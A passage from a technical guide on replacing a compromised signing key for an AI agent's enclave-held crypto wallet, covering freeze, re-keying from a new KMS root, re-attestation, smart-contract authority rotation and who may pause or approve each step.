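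2. **Freeze.** The reviewer pauses the agent's payments in the contract. Switching off the enclave would stop the agent but not a thief with a copy of the key. Depositors can still withdraw.
3. **Generate.** The developer starts KMS nodes with a new root key on machines that don't have the flaw, then starts a new signer that gets its key from them. Patched machines with the old root key aren't good enough, because anyone who copied that root can calculate the new wallet key too.
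4. **Check.** The reviewer repeats the seven checks on the signer and the KMS, with a new challenge and Intel's early list.
5. **Move the authority.** The contract registers the new public key, removes the old one and allows payments again. From then on it rejects anything signed with the old key, including payments that a thief signed earlier and kept.

Even with a quick freeze, a thief can steal $10,000 by taking $5,000 just before the limit resets at midnight and another $5,000 just after. A contract that counts spending over the previous 24 hours would prevent this.

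The fifth step should go through the usual seven-day delay, because a thief can't take anything while the contract is paused. Suppliers will receive no payments during that week. To shorten this interruption, the developer can prepare a standby signer on a different maker's hardware, with a key from a different root, and get it approved in advance. The contract can then switch to it immediately.

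Replacing the key regularly also limits the damage from unnoticed thefts, because a stolen copy is useless once the key has been replaced. Intel's three recovery rounds between May 2025 and February 2026 suggest replacing the key a few times a year. Replacement doesn't help if the new key comes from a root that someone has already copied.

### If the money were at a plain address

For an ordinary Ethereum account, a new key means a new address, and the signer has to transfer the whole balance there. Under the $5,000 limit, the transfer would take fifty days, while a thief who has the key can ignore the limit. The code therefore needs an emergency exception, which should send money only to the address of a newly attested signer, because a developer who could choose the address could steal the money.

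Even then, the thief may move the funds first. A transfer is publicly visible before the network confirms it, so the thief, who has the same key, can submit a competing transfer with a higher fee. The thief can also drain the ether the account needs to pay fees. Sending the transfer privately to a company that assembles blocks helps with the first problem but not the second. Afterwards, the thief can take any payments that customers still send to the old address.

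With a smart-contract account, the money and the address stay where they are and only the authorized key changes. Developers should check that they have one, because since 2025 Ethereum has also let an ordinary account run a contract's code. The ordinary account's original key keeps full control, so replacing the signer in that code doesn't shut out a thief who has the original key. A true contract account has its own risks, mainly bugs and misuse by whoever can change its rules.

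### Who may start the replacement

The power to stop payments can be given out more freely than the power to choose the next key.

| Action | Who may take it | Limit on abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent's payments | The developer or the reviewer, alone | Can't move money or change the key |
| Switch to the standby signer | Either one alone, during a pause | Only to the key approved in advance |
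| Register any other key | Both together | Valid attestation and a seven-day delay |
| Resume payments with the old key | Both together | Seven-day delay |
| Withdraw a deposit | The depositor | Only their own share |

A malicious reviewer could pause the wallet and refuse to resume it. That would stop the agent from operating, but depositors could still withdraw. Ending the pause automatically would be worse, because a thief could wait for it to end.

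The developer shouldn't be able to replace the reviewer during an emergency, and neither of them should have a separate administrator key that can rewrite the contract. Anyone with such a key could name their own laptop as the new signer and take $5,000 a day, or remove the limit and take everything. An emergency is when depositors are most likely to approve a change without reading it, so the contract should include these rules before the first deposit.
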